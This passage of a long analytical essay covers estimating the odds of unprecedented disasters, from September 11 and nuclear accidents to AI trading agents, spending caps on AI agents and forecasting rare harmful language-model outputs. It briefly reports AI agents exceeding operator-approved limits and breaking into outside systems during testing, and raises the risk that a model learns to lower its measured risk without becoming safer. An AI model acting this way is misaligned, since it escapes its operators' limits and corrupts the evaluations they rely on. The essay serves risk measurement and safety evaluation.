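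Three of the four largest nuclear releases came in or after March 1979, and the Soviet government did not acknowledge the fourth, the Kyshtym explosion, until 1989. A Western analyst working from official reports in 1978 could therefore have had a good record of releases, a well-fitting curve and no sign of the cluster a hundred times higher. Sornette and Ouillon suggest that the timing and location of small events may give warning as a dragon-king approaches, even though their sizes do not.

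### The attacks of September 11

The attack on the World Trade Center in 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as any earlier terrorist attack in the standard databases. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether that made it an outlier. They fitted several tail models to deadly attacks worldwide since 1968, and resampled the data many times to see how much the estimates varied. They estimated the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007 at 11% to 35%.

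A rough calculation gives such a figure. About 1,000 of the attacks killed ten or more people, and their death tolls follow a Pareto distribution with α near 1.4. The World Trade Center attack, with 2,749 deaths in their data, was 275 times the ten-death cut-off, so the expected number of attacks at least that large is 1,000 × 275^(−1.4), or 0.38. The chance of at least one is then 32%.

Clauset and Woodard's result also held when they used only data up to 1998, three years before the September 11 attacks. An analyst in 1998 could therefore have warned that an attack on this scale was quite possible within a generation, without knowing who would carry it out or how. This is the most encouraging case for learning about large failures from small ones. But the terrorism record had about 1,000 events in its tail, while the record of market-wide flash crashes has about ten. The forecast was also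 for an attack only six times as large as the worst one on record, while a civilization-wide failure would be thousands of times worse than the Flash Crash.

### The crypto cascade of October 2025

Automated forced selling of cryptocurrency set a record on October 10, 2025, after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many cryptocurrency traders borrow to enlarge their bets, and when a bet loses too much, the exchange's software immediately sells to close it. Those sales lower the price and trigger more. CoinGlass, a data company, counted about $19 billion of forced closures within 24 hours, affecting some 1.6 million traders. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and some smaller coins briefly lost most of their value. There was no market-wide circuit breaker to stop the fall.

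The 2025 cascade was a little under twice as large as the previous record, which CoinGlass put at about $10 billion on April 18, 2021. Many reports called it more than ten times larger than earlier ones because they compared it with the pandemic crash of March 2020 (about $1.2 billion) and the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 ($1.6 billion). The crypto market had also roughly doubled in value since 2021, so the 2021 and 2025 cascades were about equal as a share of the market. The 2025 total is probably too low, since Binance, the largest exchange, publishes at most one forced closure per second.

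A doubling is unremarkable, because for any α between 0.5 and 2, a new record has a 28% to 72% chance of being at least 1.9 times the old one. The history up to 2021 would have prepared an analyst well for the October 2025 cascade, provided the analyst looked up the right previous record. The cascade was still a bounded failure, but Bitcoin regained only part of its loss in the following days and fell below $90,000 in November.

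### Airliners and their seats

A physical limit can also bound the worst accident, however long the record is. The deadliest crash of a single airliner is still that of Japan Air Lines Flight 123, which killed 520 of the 524 people on board in August 1985, although airlines have flown billions of passengers since then. We can rule out a crash that kills 10,000 people on board without tail statistics, because no airliner has that many seats.

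The number of seats on the aircraft sets the ceiling, so the considerable gaps in the accident record hardly affect it. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites a finding that investigators had published final reports on only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, and notes that each of the main compilations has its own rules about which aircraft to include.

But the ceiling applies only to the people on one aircraft. In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and killed 583 people, more than either was carrying. On September 11, the two aircraft that struck the World Trade Center had fewer than 160 people aboard between them, and about 2,600 others died in and around the towers. The ceiling also rises when manufacturers build larger aircraft. Similarly, a price limit on one exchange restricts price moves only on that exchange.

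### Choosing records because they fell

Someone picked these cases knowing their outcomes, a flaw the argument from past glitches shares. Fukushima and September 11 are famous because they broke records, and a reader who knew only those two might conclude that every record will soon be broken.

Many records have gone decades without a new worst event. The deadliest chemical plant accident is still Bhopal in 1984, and the Dow's largest one-day percentage fall is still that of October 1987. This is not surprising. If the Dow's worst day was equally likely to come in any of its first 130 years, it had a 70% chance of coming in the first 91, as it did.

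Every record with more than one event was broken at some point, so the fact that one was broken is not very informative. The size of the jump is more informative, but choosing the most dramatic case distorts it. Under the Pareto formula with α = 1.4, a new record has only about an 8% chance of being at least six times the old one, so September 11 seems exceptional. But someone who looked through 20 such records would have an 81% chance of finding at least one jump that improbable.

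Hindsight also affects the fits. Wheatley and colleagues split the nuclear record at 1980 after seeing all of it. With the split, about one loss in 140 would be as large as Fukushima. When they pooled all the years, a lognormal and a Pareto with a different α for the largest losses both fitted well, and gave about one in 600 and one in 450, respectively. An analyst in early 2011 might have chosen to pool, and would not have had their database, which they compiled later.

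A fairer test would end every record at the same date, chosen without regard to what happened next. Suppose the date is the end of 1999, and the records are deaths in a terrorist attack, deaths in a single airliner crash, deaths at a chemical plant, the Dow's worst day, and the cost of a nuclear accident. The terrorism record has since been broken, and the next three still stand. The nuclear record was broken in 2011 according to the preprint's cost figures, but not according to the published ones. So one or two of the five records were broken in 27 years. Five fields are too few to give a reliable rate, and the people who chose them still knew which disasters were famous.

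## Evidence about the tail other than counting past events

An airliner's number of seats limits how many passengers a crash can kill, and no accident record is needed to establish this. A similar limit on the harm automated systems can do would bound the worst case, which the record of glitches cannot. Simulations and measurements of how close systems come to failing could also provide evidence before a disaster happens.

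### Limits on what a system can spend or control

Suppose a firm gives an AI purchasing agent an account with $10,000 in it, no credit and no other way to pay. However badly the agent behaves, the firm cannot lose more than $10,000 from that account, and it needs no record of past losses to know this. A cap can also tame a very heavy tail. Pareto losses with α = 1 and a cut-off of $1 million have no finite average. If a control stops every loss at $1 billion, the average becomes

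$1 million × (1 + ln 1,000) ≈ $7.9 million.

To work this way, a limit has to act before the damage. In simulations in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), preventing harmful actions eliminated catastrophic losses, while the ability to reverse actions made no difference to irreversible losses. An exchange's power to cancel trades is therefore not a cap, because it cannot undo a bankruptcy the trades have already caused. Srivastava and Sah point out that engineers can design and measure how quickly a kill switch works and how easily a person can override a system. They rate a system by its weakest control, since a failure can do harm through a single unguarded path.

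Even if each agent's budget is capped, the total can still be large, as with reinsurers' caps on each contract. A million agents with $10,000 each control $10 billion. An agent with no budget can also do damage by deleting records or disconnecting a power line.

Limits also fail when nobody enforces them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* rated academic designs for AI trading systems and found that none includes the controls that market rules require. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes events that leading AI developers disclosed between May and September 2026, in which agents exceeded the limits their operators had approved. During internal testing, agents broke into another organisation's live systems. In other cases, models reached real companies that should have been unreachable from the test environment.

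### When the argument for a limit is wrong

An engineer who calculates that a set of limits makes catastrophe a one-in-a-billion event has calculated its probability on the assumption that the reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is not. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

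P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineer's argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1/100,000.

That is 10,000 times the engineer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the first term smaller barely changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With that figure in place of one in a billion, the formula still gives 1 in 100,000.

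A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Even experts can get a bound wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A safety analysis for an American particle accelerator put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

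One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the claimed probability is extremely small, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no risk could ever be acceptable. They suggest finding a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about 1 in 90 million. But independence is hard to arrange. If a tenth of the flaws in one argument also undermine the other, the risk is about 1 in a million, some 90 times higher. A spending limit and a kill switch that run on the same server could easily share a flaw.

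The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. For the purchasing agent, 1% would be far too high, because a broken limit would do little more than lose the firm some money. Nobody has a good basis for choosing a figure for software that controls a national power grid.

While a cap on losses holds, it cuts off the heavy tail, so it no longer matters that the record is short and selective. When the cap fails, losses have whatever tail they would have had without it. In the Pareto example, the average loss is infinite again even if the cap fails for only one loss in a thousand. But people can test caps and count breaches without waiting for a catastrophe, so the chance of a flaw is easier to study than the catastrophe itself.

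### Simulated markets

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage ordinary investors' savings, to quantify the risk officials warned about, that the agents might all sell at once. The simulation runs in steps of one trading day. Its underlying returns come from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, spliced together in stretches that average 20 days.

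Each client's agent uses one of a few AI models to evaluate stocks, then checks the client's risk every day and trades. Half of the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Their orders move prices in proportion to the square root of the order imbalance, so an imbalance four times as large moves the price twice as far. The next risk check uses the new prices.

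Kohli measured the five-day fall in the market caused by the agents themselves, using the size of fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. That fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, at 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15%, so a regulator who watched only everyday price movements would have missed the danger.

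The falls did not grow when more clients relied on the same AI model. An agent that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions mostly move money between stocks. Shared risk rules are more dangerous because they make agents sell everything at the same time. Staggering those rules, spreading trades over five days and limiting the agents' share of trading under stress cut the measure by 63%, while dividing clients among ten equally popular providers made no difference. By contrast, the crash simulated in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* came from correlation between the models' decisions. Kohli also found that variety helps when a single provider's model goes wrong. A shock to a provider serving 80% of agents lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for a shock to one of ten equal providers.

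Kohli then replayed seven real declines with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The table shows the 20 stocks' peak-to-trough fall and how many percentage points the agents added to it, with and without the three safeguards.

| Decline | Fall without agents | Added by agents | Added with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.53 | 0.67 |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | 1.09 | −0.38 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −1.48 | −1.11 |
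| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.78 | 0.31 |
| 2018 | 23.2% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.58 | 2.52 |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The agents did the most harm in the fast crash of 2020. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, which left the lowest point slightly higher. Each figure averages only three runs, and the 95% range for 2020 with safeguards is about zero to five points.

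All of these outcomes are bounded failures, but the bound depends on assumptions about how selling moves prices. Under a simpler law in which impact is proportional to the size of the order, suppose that each fall triggers selling that causes a further fall κ times as large. An initial fall of Δp then grows to

Δp / (1 − κ).

The selloff doubles if κ is 0.5, becomes 20 times as large if κ is 0.95, and never stops if κ reaches 1. The square-root law prevents this in the main simulation because each extra sale moves the price less. Kohli also simulated buyers retreating during turbulence, which let the same order move prices up to twice as far, and the markets stayed stable. When orders could move prices up to three times as far, one of the three simulated markets collapsed without limit, although the safeguards kept all three stable. Whether the simulated failure was bounded therefore depended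 on how far buyers withdrew.

Kohli says the simulation cannot stand in for data on trading by AI agents, which do not yet exist at scale. It covers no bonds, currencies or smaller companies, and its agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. Other investors appear only through the price formula, so the simulation leaves out the bargain hunters Cowen expects to stop a crash and the traders who might profit from making one worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on AI speculators that could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The simulation also cannot show a machine-speed glitch, because it runs in daily steps and the whole Flash Crash would fit inside one.

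Simulation avoids the bias from having survived, since a researcher can record a simulated market's collapse. It also allows a much longer record, and Kohli's paper covers 995 simulated economies. But its 20 companies all have prices for the full 33 years, so firms that failed are missing, and no single day's outside shock can be worse than one that really occurred. The size of the largest losses still depends on assumptions that data from ordinary trading do little to test.

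### Near misses with a known denominator

A near miss is useful evidence only if we know how many chances there were for one to happen. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends stating what the denominator of every rate counts and not reporting a tail figure without a defensible loss distribution.

Suppose an exchange receives a billion automated orders. Its first check misses 100,000 faulty ones, its second misses 100 of those, and its last check stops all 100. By the rule of three, the chance that the last check fails is at most 3%. Multiplying this by the 100 in a billion orders that reach it gives an upper bound of 3 disasters per billion orders. A billion orders without a disaster would give the same bound, so the log of near misses has not tightened it.

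The log becomes more useful when engineers also test the last check. If the check stops 10,000 faulty test orders in a row, the limit on its failure rate drops to 0.03%, and the limit on disasters drops to 3 per 100 billion orders. This assumes that the test orders resemble the real faulty orders that get that far. The log also gives early warning. If the number of orders reaching the last check rose from 100 to 1,000, that would show that the earlier checks were weakening, even if no disaster followed.

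*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* notes that the UN's scientific panel on AI has called for incident reports like those in aviation and medicine. For AI agents, the number of tasks attempted would be the equivalent of the mileage that California collects.

AI companies know how many conversations their models have, so they can estimate how often a model misbehaves in them. OpenAI tested a method that takes past conversations with users, has a new model rewrite the final reply, and counts how often the reply is undesirable. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from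 deliberately difficult prompts. Agents that use tools, which are the systems most likely to cause a machine-speed glitch, were the hardest cases because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other programs that the test has to imitate.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the others will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

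Repeating every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. They could then estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that small changes in wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so measuring one request precisely gives little information about similar ones.

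Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled this second problem by forecasting how dangerous the worst of many untried requests would be. They measured the probability p that each test request produces the harmful behaviour and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each was and extended a straight line through them.

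Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

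Jones and colleagues compared such forecasts with the results of larger tests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a method that assumed a lognormal shape were too low 72% of the time. But their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, and they drew the test and deployment requests from the same source. People send popular models billions of requests a day, and some people adapt their requests to whatever has worked before.

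The method assumes a smooth tail because the forecast has no other basis for extrapolating. Jones and colleagues assumed the exponential tail, called the Gumbel, which is one of the three shapes in extreme value theory and the one for which the line is straight. Ten points cannot show whether the line bends further out, or whether a separate group of far more dangerous requests, like dragon-kings, lies beyond it.

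*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of such a group. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts probably won't include one, but ten billion prompts in real use will include about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one of the larger misses.

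To fix this, they train the model until its tail follows the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model might learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, so developers should check it with tests not used in training. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that some estimates from other methods collapse to zero for the rarest events, which a developer could mistake for proof of safety.

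These methods largely solve the problem of a short record, because a laboratory can collect thousands of measurements before anything goes wrong. They also avoid selective reporting, since the researchers keep every result. However, a test can still leave out the kind of request that matters, and the heavy-tail problem remains because the methods assume that the line stays straight.

Using the same approach for machine-speed glitches would require a score for how close each one came to running out of control, such as the number of offers to buy left when prices were lowest. Exchanges have the data to calculate this for shares, but not for a cascade of defaults between banks.
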